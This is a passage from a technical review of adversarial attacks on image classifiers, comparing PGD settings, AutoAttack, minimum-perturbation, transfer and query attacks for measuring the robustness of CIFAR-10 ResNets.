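Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops one very large gradient from dominating the total. With μ = 0 the method is BIM, and with μ = 1, the paper's usual setting, every past gradient counts equally. If a pixel value's scaled gradients in three steps are 5, 3 and −2, BIM moves the value up twice and then down. With μ = 1 the running totals are 5, 8 and 6, so the momentum method moves it up all three times.

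Momentum helps most when the attacker cannot see the target network. Ten-step attacks built against Inception v3 succeeded on a different network, Inception v4, for 22.8% of the images without momentum and 48.8% with it. Against Inception v3 itself, both versions reached 100%. For attacks built and tested on the 152-layer ResNet, momentum slightly lowered the success rate, from 98.6% to 98.5%, so a white-box attack on an undefended ResNet can do without it.

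### How much the extra steps matter on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues tested one-step and multi-step attacks on the full CIFAR-10 test set at 8/255, a budget that *SORA* (2026) still uses. They used two architectures, a "simple" ResNet and a "wide" version with ten times as many filters per layer. PGD moved 2/255 per step. The table gives the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly.

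| Network | Clean | FGSM | FGSM after a small random change | Seven-step PGD | Twenty-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, undefended | 92.7 | 27.5 | 19.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Wide, undefended | 95.2 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Wide, trained on FGSM examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide, trained on PGD examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 60.3 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

For the simple undefended network, going from one step to seven at the same budget lowered accuracy by another 26.3 percentage points, or 2,630 images. Going from seven steps to twenty caused 40 more misclassifications. The 27.5% accuracy under FGSM is therefore a poor estimate of the network's true robust accuracy, which is at most 0.8%.

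Testing with FGSM alone can make a network look more robust than it is. The network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate on FGSM images than on unmodified ones, and would have looked like the most robust in the table if FGSM had been the only test. Under PGD, it classified no images correctly. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples, which the network had learned to recognise.

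*Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* (2021) also compares one-step and many-step attacks, but at a smaller budget, on an undefended 18-layer network with a ResNet-like design and 92.76% clean accuracy. At 3/255, FGSM left 17.2% of the originally correct images correct, and BIM with ten steps of 1/255 left 0.5%. As shares of the whole test set, these are about 16.0% and 0.5%. FGSM did more damage here at 3/255 than to Mądry and colleagues' simple network at 8/255. Overshooting would produce this pattern, but the comparison can't prove that FGSM overshot because the networks are different.

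FGSM and PGD should perform more similarly at small enough budgets. Mądry and colleagues observed that for smaller ε the loss is often linear enough that FGSM finds examples close to PGD's. They also plotted the loss between original images and the finished adversarial images. FGSM's direction sometimes raised the loss faster than PGD's near the original image, but PGD's loss was always higher by the edge of the 8/255 budget.

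Extra steps can matter more than access to the network's weights. Mądry and colleagues built seven-step PGD images against a separately trained copy of the simple network, and these images reduced the original's accuracy to 6.6%. FGSM with full access to the original's weights reduced it only to 27.5%.

### Step size and number of steps

The step size α and the number of steps N have to be set together, because a pixel value can change by at most N × α. Ten steps of 2/255 can move it by up to 20/255, more than enough for a budget of 8/255. But twenty steps of 0.1/255 can move it by only 2/255, so an attack that starts from the original image would in effect test a budget of 2/255, even if the results were reported for 8/255.

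A random start changes the calculation. A pixel value that begins at one end of its range has to travel 2ε to reach the other end. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) sets the step size to 2ε/50 for a 50-step attack so that every permitted image is within reach. For 100 steps, Mądry and colleagues used 2.5ε/100, which leaves some movement to spare once a value has reached the boundary. Other published schedules range from just enough to many times more:

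| Source | Steps and step size | Greatest distance a pixel value can travel |
|---|---|---|
| Dong, Liao and colleagues | 10 steps of ε/10 | ε |
| Kurakin and colleagues, for budgets up to 16/255 | 1.25ε steps of 1 (on the 0-to-255 scale) | 1.25ε |
| *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* | 50 steps of 2ε/50 | 2ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, varying the budget | 100 steps of 2.5ε/100 | 2.5ε |
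| Dong, Fu and colleagues | 20 steps of 0.15ε | 3ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, at 8/255 | 20 steps of 2/255 | 5ε |

The top two schedules start from the original image. When the steps add up to exactly ε, a pixel value reaches the boundary only if its gradient never changes sign.

A step can also be too large. Take the margin m(t) = 1 − 3t + 1.8t² again, with a budget of 2/255, and suppose the attack starts at the original image and moves only along this direction. The network is wrong between t = 0.46 and t = 1.21, where the margin is negative. With steps of 0.25/255, the attack reaches t = 0.25, where the margin is 0.36, and then t = 0.5, where the margin is −0.05. Further steps would take it past the lowest point, where the gradient changes sign, and it would then alternate between t = 0.75 and t = 1, where the network is also wrong. With steps of 2/255, the attack jumps to t = 2, where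 the gradient has the opposite sign, so the next step returns it to t = 0. It alternates between these two points and never lands in the range where the network is wrong, however many steps it takes.

To measure accuracy across a range of budgets, PGD should use a step size that is a fixed fraction of ε. A step size of 2/255 suits a budget of 8/255 but is four times a budget of 0.5/255. At the smaller budget, each step moves every pixel value with a non-zero gradient to one end of its allowed range, so PGD becomes a series of FGSM-like jumps between these extremes.

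*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compared step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 defended networks. Each attack used 100 steps and five restarts, with and without momentum. The table shows the robust accuracy of four of the CIFAR-10 networks under PGD without momentum, using the cross-entropy loss at ε = 8/255.

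| Network | Clean | ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 87.14 | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 |
| Wide ResNet with a defence based on its input gradients | 93.79 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 9.67 |
| ResNet-110 with a defence based on its hidden layers | 89.16 | 17.04 | 13.79 | 4.39 |
| ResNet-110 trained with a replacement for cross-entropy | 93.52 | 85.72 | 85.73 | 85.67 |

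On the adversarially trained network, the two smaller step sizes differ by 0.1 points, and 2ε is 1.6 points worse. This is the usual pattern, but the ResNet-110 with the hidden-layer defence reverses it. Croce and Hein think that such defences distort the loss so much that following the gradient closely no longer works, and that large steps do better because they act as a partly informed random search. For the network in the last row, the step size makes no difference because the problem is the loss function.

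A step size of ε/4 with momentum most often left the lowest accuracy, averaging 54.84% across the 43 networks under cross-entropy. Croce and Hein's own attack, which is part of AutoAttack and adjusts its step size automatically, averaged 54.00%. None of the networks was an ordinary undefended ResNet, but the result probably applies to one too, since small steps worked well wherever the gradients were informative.

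### Restarts

A restart runs PGD again from a new random point, and the image counts as misclassified if any run succeeds. Five restarts take up to five times as much computation as one run, so they are useful only if some runs succeed on images where others fail.

Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five CIFAR-10 images until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final loss values were close together, with no extreme outliers, but the final images were about as far apart as random points within the budget would be, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. An image therefore has many separate adversarial versions that raise the loss by about the same amount, and most runs find one.

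From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient methods rarely find. Their own results include a case where PGD fails. A network they had trained on handwritten digits seemed to withstand large L2 perturbations under PGD, but it was far weaker against an attack that doesn't use gradients.

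Adding steps often lowers accuracy as much as adding restarts, with less computation. Chiang and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.031. Robust accuracy was 47.04% after one run of 20 steps and 45.29% after one run of 100 steps. Ten restarts of 20 steps each lowered it to 45.21%, which is eight more images fooled than in the 100-step run, for twice as many gradient computations. Chiang and colleagues' own variant, which draws a new random step size for each pixel value at every step, reached 45.20% in a single 100-step run.

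If the runs end at similar losses, restarts can only change the result for images whose typical final loss is close to the point where the network's prediction changes. For an undefended ResNet at 8/255, hardly any images are close to that point, because nearly all are far past it. At 0.5/255 many are close to it, so restarts are likely to be more useful at small budgets.

### Stopping at the first success

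An attack can make the network misclassify an image at one step and then return it to the correct class at a later step, as in the m(t) example. An evaluation that checks only the final image would then count the attack as a failure. Checking after every step avoids this and adds almost no computation, because the forward pass for the next gradient already produces the logits. Chiang and colleagues end each attack as soon as the network misclassifies the image.

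Stopping early also saves most of the computing time on an undefended network. If half the images in a batch are misclassified after three steps, the attack can drop them and run the remaining steps only on the others. But an image saved at that point may be only just misclassified, so rounding is more likely to undo the attack. Letting the attack continue and checking the rounded image after each step is a better way to measure rounded accuracy at 1/255 and 2/255.

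### Which loss to maximise

PGD normally maximises the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein write its gradient as

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) × ∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i × ∇ₓz_i

where z_i is the logit of class i, p_i is its probability, y is the true class and the sum runs over the other classes. When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so every term shrinks towards zero.

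With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy is the gradient of the margin multiplied by −1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin. The multiplier has a size of 0.12 at a margin of 2, 0.000045 at 10 and 0.000000002 at 20. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so this shrinking does no harm until rounding affects the result. Networks usually run in single precision, which stores about seven significant digits. From a margin of about 17, the computer rounds p_y to exactly 1, and the term for the true class disappears from the formula. The gradient then reflects only how to raise the other logits, not how to lower the true one. At still larger margins the remaining terms also round to zero, and the pixel values stop changing because the sign of zero is zero.

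A margin loss avoids this. Carlini and Wagner's version is the largest wrong logit minus the true class's logit:

loss = max z_i (over i ≠ y) − z_y

This is the logit margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Its gradient is the difference between two logit gradients, with no probability factors, so it does not shrink as confidence grows. The loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it too. Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss, which does not depend on that scale.

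The ResNet-110 trained with a replacement for cross-entropy shows how much the choice of attack loss can matter. PGD with the cross-entropy loss, 100 steps and five restarts left its accuracy at about 86% whatever the step size. With the margin loss and the same number of steps and restarts, PGD reduced accuracy to between 0.54% and 1.88%. The network had almost no robustness at 8/255, but a test with the cross-entropy loss would have placed it far above every adversarially trained network of its time.

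Croce and Hein also showed that scale alone can cause the failure. They took a defended ResNet-18 on which almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and divided its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. Dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change which is largest, so the network's predictions stayed the same. But far fewer gradient entries were zero, and PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

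Cross-entropy sometimes works better than the margin loss. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, PGD with a step size of ε/4 reduced accuracy to 44.83% with cross-entropy and 45.82% with the margin loss. Each loss may also succeed on images where the other fails, so it makes sense to run both and count an image as misclassified if either attack succeeds.

An undefended ResNet trained with ordinary cross-entropy can be very confident, but the cross-entropy attack usually works on most of its images, though it may miss the last few percent. PGD with 20 steps left Mądry and colleagues' wide undefended network at 3.5% accuracy, but seven-step PGD images built against a separately trained copy left it at 0.0%. Those images were within the same budget, so the network's true robust accuracy was also 0.0%, and the white-box attack had missed about 350 images. Mądry and colleagues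 don't explain why. Vanishing gradients are one possible cause, although a copy trained in the same way should then have had the same problem.

### Settings for an undefended ResNet

These settings should be enough for an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet at every budget from 0.25/255 to 16/255:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting point | A new random point within the budget for each run |
| Step size | ε/4, which is 2/255 at a budget of 8/255 and 0.0625/255 at 0.25/255 |
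| Steps per run | 50 |
| Runs | One with cross-entropy, then four with the margin loss on the images still classified correctly |
| Momentum | None |
| Stopping | At the first wrong answer |
| Order of budgets | Smallest first, leaving out images already misclassified at a smaller budget |

The step size, ε/4, comes from Croce and Hein's comparison, and at ε = 8/255 it matches the one Mądry and colleagues used. Fifty steps of this size can move a pixel value across its allowed range, from −ε to +ε around the original, about six times, so the total distance the steps can cover does not limit the attack. Most of the runs use the margin loss because the images that survive the cross-entropy run may include some with vanishing gradients.

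An image misclassified at one budget counts as misclassified at every larger one, so measured accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, even if the attack overshoots. Carrying results forward this way would hide an attack that had stopped working at large budgets, so the number of images each budget's own attack misclassifies is also worth recording.

FGSM is still useful as a baseline. It takes one gradient per image, and accuracy under PGD should be no higher than under FGSM at the same budget. If it is higher, PGD's settings or code contain a mistake.

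The settings require at most 50 × 5 × 10,000 = 2.5 million gradient computations for each budget. That is about as many as 50 passes through the 50,000 training images, or a sixth of the 300 passes used to train Dadalto's ResNet-18. The actual number will be much lower at budgets of 2/255 and above, where most images need only a few steps. Budgets below 1/255 take most of the time, because many images have no adversarial version within those budgets and the attack runs all 250 steps on each of them.

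## AutoAttack, minimum-perturbation and black-box attacks

PGD requires the user to choose a step size and a loss, and a poor choice can make a weak network look robust. AutoAttack fixes both choices in advance and adds two attacks that search differently. Other attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, or work without the network's weights. On an undefended ResNet, adding these attacks to PGD hardly changes the measured accuracy at 8/255, but some of them can measure the whole accuracy-budget curve, which plots robust accuracy against the budget, with less computation.

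### APGD: a step size that adjusts itself

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to run with the same settings on every network, so that nobody has to tune it for each new defence. It consists of four attacks, and an image counts as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

The first is Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of each pixel value's allowed range, and reduces it when progress stalls. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

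- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The last check left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack continues from the image with the highest loss so far. To pass the first check, at least 17 of the 22 steps must be successful. With a budget of 8/255, failing the first check would reduce the step size from 16/255 to 8/255, and failing the second as well would reduce it to 4/255. The attack can therefore explore the whole allowed region with large steps before refining the best image found with smaller ones. APGD also uses momentum by combining 75% of the new gradient step with 25% of the previous move.

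The timing of the checks depends on the planned length of the run, so a longer run explores for longer before it starts to refine. In Croce and Hein's tests on adversarially trained networks, longer runs raised the loss more slowly but ended at a higher value. PGD with a fixed step size levelled off early unless the steps were extremely small, and even then it did no better. APGD with cross-entropy did better than the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 defended networks. Most of the exceptions were the kind of defence on which very large steps work best.

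### The DLR loss

AutoAttack's second attack is APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The maximum is taken over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The first bracket is the logit margin, so the loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the image. For a correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0.

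Multiplying every logit by 10 multiplies both brackets by 10, so the ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither bracket. The picture of a cat with logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for everything else has a DLR loss of −2/5, or −0.4. With logits of 50, 30 and 0, the DLR loss is −20/50, which is also −0.4. But the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.17 to about 0.000000002, and single-precision arithmetic loses most of its gradient. Rescaling leaves the DLR loss unchanged for every image, so the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixel values is unchanged too.

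The margin loss from the previous section avoids most of the same problems and performs about as well as DLR on average. Over the 43 networks, APGD left an average accuracy of 49.46% with the margin loss, 48.53% with DLR and 54.00% with cross-entropy. But the margin loss has worse failures, leaving accuracy 21 points higher than DLR did on one network, and it never beat DLR by more than 5 points.

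AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which replaces the strongest wrong class with a chosen class t:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator has to change because, if the target were the third-ranked class, the original ratio would equal −1 and its gradient would be zero for as long as the network classified the image correctly. AutoAttack makes one 100-step run for each of nine target classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 44.28% accuracy under this attack, compared with 46.03% under five restarts of the untargeted version. Another defended Wide ResNet had 35.93% accuracy, compared with 48.41% under the untargeted version.

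### FAB and Square

The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat, much as DeepFool does. AutoAttack runs it for 100 steps on each of nine target classes.

Square, the fourth attack, uses no gradients, so making gradients useless does not protect against it. The attack changes the pixel values in a randomly placed square, runs the network, and keeps the change only if the output scores have moved closer to an error. It makes up to 5,000 queries, and the squares shrink as it proceeds.

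The table shows the accuracy of five of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 networks under each attack. The budget was 8/255 for all but the last network, where it was 0.031.

| Defended network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Wide ResNet with a variant of adversarial training | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
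| ResNet-110 trained with a replacement for cross-entropy | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Wide ResNet with a defence based on its input gradients | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| DenseNet-121 with a discontinuous output | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On Mądry and colleagues' network, the other three attacks together succeeded on only 71 images that the first had missed, compared with more than 4,000 on the DenseNet. FAB failed on every image for the DenseNet, whose output jumps as the input changes, while Square did better there than any gradient attack. The four attacks combined left the DenseNet with 18.50% accuracy, but this was still an overestimate of its robustness, since Square with ten restarts and 10,000 queries left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

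Each of AutoAttack's four attacks does much worse than the best of the other three on at least one network. The largest gap was 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square, 59 for FAB and 12 for targeted DLR. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 defended networks, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's accuracy was 0.03 points higher than the original figure, which came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

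### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

A long PGD run with restarts can still overestimate a defence's robustness by several points. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 on one-step adversarial examples. At 8/255, its accuracy was 51.31% under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The clean accuracies reported beside these figures differ (81.67% and 79.81%), so the figures probably come from separate training runs, and the attacks may not account for the whole 8.9-point gap.

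The same paper also compared 24 ways of training a ResNet-18 under one protocol. For 20 of them, accuracy was 4 to 7 points lower under AutoAttack than under 50-step PGD. The gap was 2.0 points for ordinary PGD training (46.31% to 44.33%) but 13.1 points for a faster method called SSAT (51.46% to 38.33%). As a result, SSAT was about 5 points more accurate than ordinary PGD training under 50-step PGD, but 6 points less accurate under AutoAttack.

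All of these networks had defences. On the undefended ResNet-56 that Dong and colleagues tested, 20 steps of BIM (PGD without the random start) reduced accuracy to 0.0% at 8/255, so AutoAttack could not have lowered it further. AutoAttack is more useful at budgets of 2/255 and below, where the network still classifies some images correctly after PGD and another attack may cause it to misclassify a few of them.

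AutoAttack also takes little compute when few images survive, because it runs its attacks in sequence and drops each image once an attack succeeds on it. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) counted each forward pass and each backward pass as one query. AutoAttack averaged fewer than 200 queries per image on three networks whose accuracy fell to zero at 8/255, and about 6,700 on a network that kept 67.8% accuracy. These averages imply nearly 10,000 queries for each image that survives all four attacks.

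### DeepFool

AutoAttack's result applies to one budget. A minimum-perturbation attack instead estimates how large a budget each image needs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced one of the earliest for deep networks in *DeepFool* (2015). It begins with a case that has an exact answer, a two-class linear classifier:

f(x) = w·x + b

The sign of f(x) determines the class, so the boundary is where f(x) = 0. The shortest L2 path to the boundary is perpendicular to it and has length |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. Under an L-infinity limit, moving every pixel value by t in whichever direction moves f(x) toward zero changes f(x) by t × ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The smallest t that reaches the boundary is therefore |f(x)|/‖w‖₁.

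A ResNet is not linear and has ten classes, so DeepFool treats it as linear around the current image, moves to the nearest estimated boundary and then repeats the calculation. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the update for the L2 norm, and *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, notes that the method extends to other norms. The L-infinity version works like this:

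1. Compute the ten logits and the gradient of each one with respect to the pixel values.
2. For each wrong class i, compute the gap z_y − z_i and the gradient difference wᵢ = ∇z_i − ∇z_y.
3. Estimate the distance to each class as dᵢ = (z_y − z_i)/‖wᵢ‖₁, and pick the class with the smallest distance.
4. Change every pixel value by dᵢ × sign(wᵢ), and clip the result to the range 0 to 1.
5. Stop if the network's answer is now wrong. Otherwise return to step 1 with the new image.

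For the L2 version, step 3 divides by ‖wᵢ‖₂, and step 4 adds dᵢ × wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖₂.

DeepFool moves towards the class with the smallest estimated distance, which may not be the one with the second-largest logit. Suppose that, for a picture of a cat, the cat logit is 2 above dog and 5 above ship, and the gradient differences have L1 norms of 400 and 1,250. The estimated distance to dog is 2/400 = 0.005, or about 1.3/255, and the distance to ship is 5/1,250 = 0.004, or about 1.0/255. DeepFool moves towards ship because a smaller perturbation should close that gap.

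DeepFool repeats its linear estimate to correct for curvature. The earlier example had the margin m(t) = 1 − 3t + 1.8t², which first reaches zero at t = 0.4607. If DeepFool moved only along that direction, its first estimate would take it to t = 0.333, where the margin is still 0.2. The second would take it to 0.444, with a margin of 0.02, and the third to 0.4603. This is Newton's method for finding a zero. On a margin with this shape, every estimate falls short, so implementations usually enlarge the perturbation slightly, often by 2%, to push the image over the boundary.

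*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that DeepFool is a heuristic with no guarantee of finding the minimum perturbation. The boundary that looks nearest from the original image may not be the nearest one, and DeepFool stops at the first error without then shrinking the perturbation. On the adversarially trained network in Dong and colleagues' benchmark, DeepFool's median perturbation was 0.040, while BIM with a binary search over the budget found a median of 0.030. At a budget of 8/255, the network's accuracy was 56.5% under DeepFool and 48.3% under BIM. DeepFool is therefore better for a rough first estimate of the accuracy curve than for the final measurement.

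### C&W and FMN

The attack of Carlini and Wagner, usually called C&W, puts the size of the change and the error into one expression and minimises their sum:

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c × max(z_y − max z_i, 0)

While the network classifies the image correctly, the second term is positive and pushes the image towards an error. Once the network is wrong, that term is zero and the optimiser only shrinks the perturbation. The attack finds c by binary search, because the image never crosses the decision boundary if c is too small, and the perturbation is bigger than necessary if c is too large. Dong and colleagues ran 100 steps with the Adam optimiser. This form of the attack measures perturbations in L2, so its results don't belong on an L-infinity curve.

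FMN (fast minimum-norm) works with several norms, including L-infinity. Like PGD, it takes gradient steps inside a limit on perturbation size, but it changes the limit during the run. It shrinks the limit towards the smallest successful perturbation so far after each success and expands it after each failure. The adjustments become smaller over time, so the limit settles near the smallest perturbation the attack can find. Scionis and colleagues built APGD-min, a similar version of APGD that sets its first limit with a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary.

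### One run for the whole curve

A minimum-perturbation attack returns one number per image, and counting the images above each budget gives the whole curve. If five images have minimum perturbations of 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.4 and 2.6 (in 255ths), the accuracies are:

| Budget (255ths) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

PGD with a budget of 2/255 would fool the first four images, but finding out which of them a budget of 0.5/255 could also fool would take another run. The grid of budgets recommended earlier needs seven PGD runs, one for each non-zero budget.

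DeepFool and FMN return upper bounds on the true minimum perturbations, so the measured curve may overestimate accuracy but cannot underestimate it. Results from several attacks can be combined by keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image. A PGD success at 1/255 can also be included, because it proves that the image's minimum perturbation is at most 1/255.

### Transfer attacks

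A transfer attack needs no information from the target network, not even its predictions. The attacker trains a substitute network on the same or similar data, uses a white-box attack on the substitute to make adversarial images, and then tries those images on the target.

How well a transfer attack works depends heavily on the substitute. A separately trained copy cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' undefended network to 6.6%. At the same budget of 8/255, Dong and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-56 using a substitute trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and BIM left its accuracy at 70.3%. They chose this substitute because most of their targets had defences, and images made against weaker networks rarely fool robust ones. The poor match between the TRADES substitute and the undefended target probably explains most of the difference from Mądry and colleagues'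 result.

Momentum did not help the attack in that comparison, where it left the model with 71.5% accuracy. It did help on ImageNet, and Dong and colleagues suggest that BIM fits its perturbation too closely to the substitute model when images are larger.

### Query attacks

A score-based attacker can't see the weights but can submit images and read the probability of each class. NES and SPSA use those probabilities to estimate the gradient. They try small random changes to the image and measure how the loss responds:

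ĝ = (1/q) × Σ [L(x + σuⱼ) − L(x − σuⱼ)]/(2σ) × uⱼ

Each uⱼ is a random direction, q is the number of directions and σ sets the size of the trial changes. NES draws the entries of uⱼ from a normal distribution, while SPSA sets each one to +1 or −1 at random. The estimate shifts towards uⱼ if moving along it raises the loss, and away from uⱼ if moving along it lowers the loss. Both attacks then take signed steps, as BIM does.

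Dong and colleagues used 100 directions and a σ of 0.001. Each direction takes two queries, so one gradient estimate takes 200. Their limit of 20,000 queries per image therefore allows 100 steps. A white-box attacker gets the exact gradient from one forward and one backward pass.

NATTACK, another score-based attack, looks for a normal distribution around the image whose random samples are likely to fool the network, rather than estimating the gradient. On the adversarially trained network at 8/255, NES left 65.5% accuracy, SPSA 61.1% and NATTACK 48.6%. BIM, which has full access to the weights, left 48.3%. With enough queries, an attacker who sees only probabilities can therefore lower this network's accuracy almost as much as BIM does. All three query attacks reduced the undefended ResNet-56's accuracy to 0.0%.

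Decision-based attackers see only the final label. The Boundary attack, for example, starts from random pixel values that the network misclassifies and takes a random walk along the decision boundary to find a smaller perturbation. Dong and colleagues could test their two decision-based attacks only under the L2 norm.

Someone who has downloaded a ResNet has its weights and doesn't need black-box attacks to break it. Square is still worth running as a check, because if it succeeds on images where gradient-based attacks don't, those attacks are missing adversarial examples that exist.

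### How to rank attacks

Papers on new attacks usually report that they beat older ones, but the comparisons use different networks, budgets and amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same query limit. Its code wraps the network, counts every forward and backward pass, and stops the attack at the limit. It also keeps the best adversarial image from the whole run, because many implementations return only the last one. The study found five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack gave inconsistent results.

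The ranking uses an optimality index based on whole curves. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest perturbation that any attack found, which gives the lowest curve the whole pool can produce. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this combined curve reaches zero, ρ the clean accuracy, A the area under one attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* the area under the combined curve. Then

optimality = (ρε₀ − A)/(ρε₀ − A*)

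An attack scores 1 if it matches the smallest known perturbation for every image, and 0 if it finds no adversarial example within ε₀. For a network with 95% clean accuracy and an ε₀ of 4/255, ρε₀ is 3.8 in units of 1/255. If A is 1.1 and A* is 1.0 in the same units, the index is (3.8 − 1.1)/(3.8 − 1.0), or 96.4%. The attack's overall score is its average index over several networks.

The index compares attacks only with each other, so it can't reveal a perturbation that all of them missed. It also depends on the hardest image, which sets ε₀. If one image raised ε₀ to 8/255 in the example and the two areas hardly changed, the index would rise to 98.5%, although the attack was no better. Scores close to 100% are therefore normal, and a gap of half a point can be meaningful.

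Different attacks succeed on different images, so a combination can do better than any single attack. Scionis and colleagues built such combinations from minimum-perturbation attacks, using 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. They chose the attacks on 17 of the networks and tested the combinations on the other 13. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average index most per extra query. It produced combinations with total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. The smallest L-infinity combination consists of FMN and APGD-min, with APGD-min using both the cross-entropy and DLR losses.

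The team ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per network and joined the points with straight lines, because AutoAttack does not produce a curve. Under L-infinity, the 12,000-query combination matched or beat AutoAttack's index on 10 of the 13 held-out networks. The differences were small, with averages of 99.57% for the combination and 99.23% for AutoAttack.

At the standard L-infinity budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, AutoAttack was slightly stronger. The combination matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 networks and left accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. The biggest gap on any held-out network was 0.9 points, in AutoAttack's favour. Under L2, the combination lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack. Someone who needs only the L-infinity accuracy at 8/255 has little reason to replace AutoAttack, but for a full curve of accuracy against budget,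 one run of the combination can take less compute than running AutoAttack at ten budgets.

These results don't show which attack is best on an ordinary ResNet, because all 30 networks had defences. The pool also contains only gradient-based attacks, so the combinations could badly overestimate the robustness of a network like the DenseNet whose weakness Square revealed.

### The case against a single budget

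Scionis and colleagues argue that robustness is a curve over perturbation budgets, and that testing at one budget gives a single point on it. Two networks' curves can cross, so the network that looks stronger at 8/255 may be weaker at another budget. They recalculated AutoAttack's rankings over a range of budgets. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places, and under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. They propose ranking defences by the area under the curve, though they acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a network is strong at small budgets or large ones.

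Their evidence is weaker for L-infinity, where they found only one pair of networks whose accuracy ranking changed beyond the standard budget. Dong and colleagues had found another such pair. A network trained with TRADES was more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255), where the changes to the image are very large.

### Which attack to use

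For an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet, one run of FMN gives the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation budget, and running PGD at the chosen budgets checks it. AutoAttack is worth adding at 8/255, for comparison with published results, and at 1/255, where many images are still classified correctly. The query counts below are per image, and each forward or backward pass counts as one query.

| Purpose | Attack | What the attacker needs | Cost |
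|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for checking PGD | FGSM | Weights | 2 queries per budget |
| Accuracy at chosen budgets | PGD with the settings given earlier | Weights | Up to 500 queries per budget |
| Comparison with published results | AutoAttack | Weights | About 200 queries per budget if no images survive, and nearly 10,000 for each survivor |
| Quick sketch of the curve | DeepFool | Weights | About 11 queries per step, for up to 100 steps |
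| Whole curve in one run | FMN | Weights | Up to 1,000 queries |
| Closer estimate of the whole curve | Scionis and colleagues' combinations | Weights | 4,000 to 12,000 queries |
| Minimum L2 perturbation | C&W | Weights | About 200 queries for each value of c |
| Check on the gradient attacks | Square | Class scores | Up to 5,000 queries per budget |
| Attack through a service that returns probabilities | NES, SPSA or NATTACK | Class scores | Up to 20,000 queries per budget |
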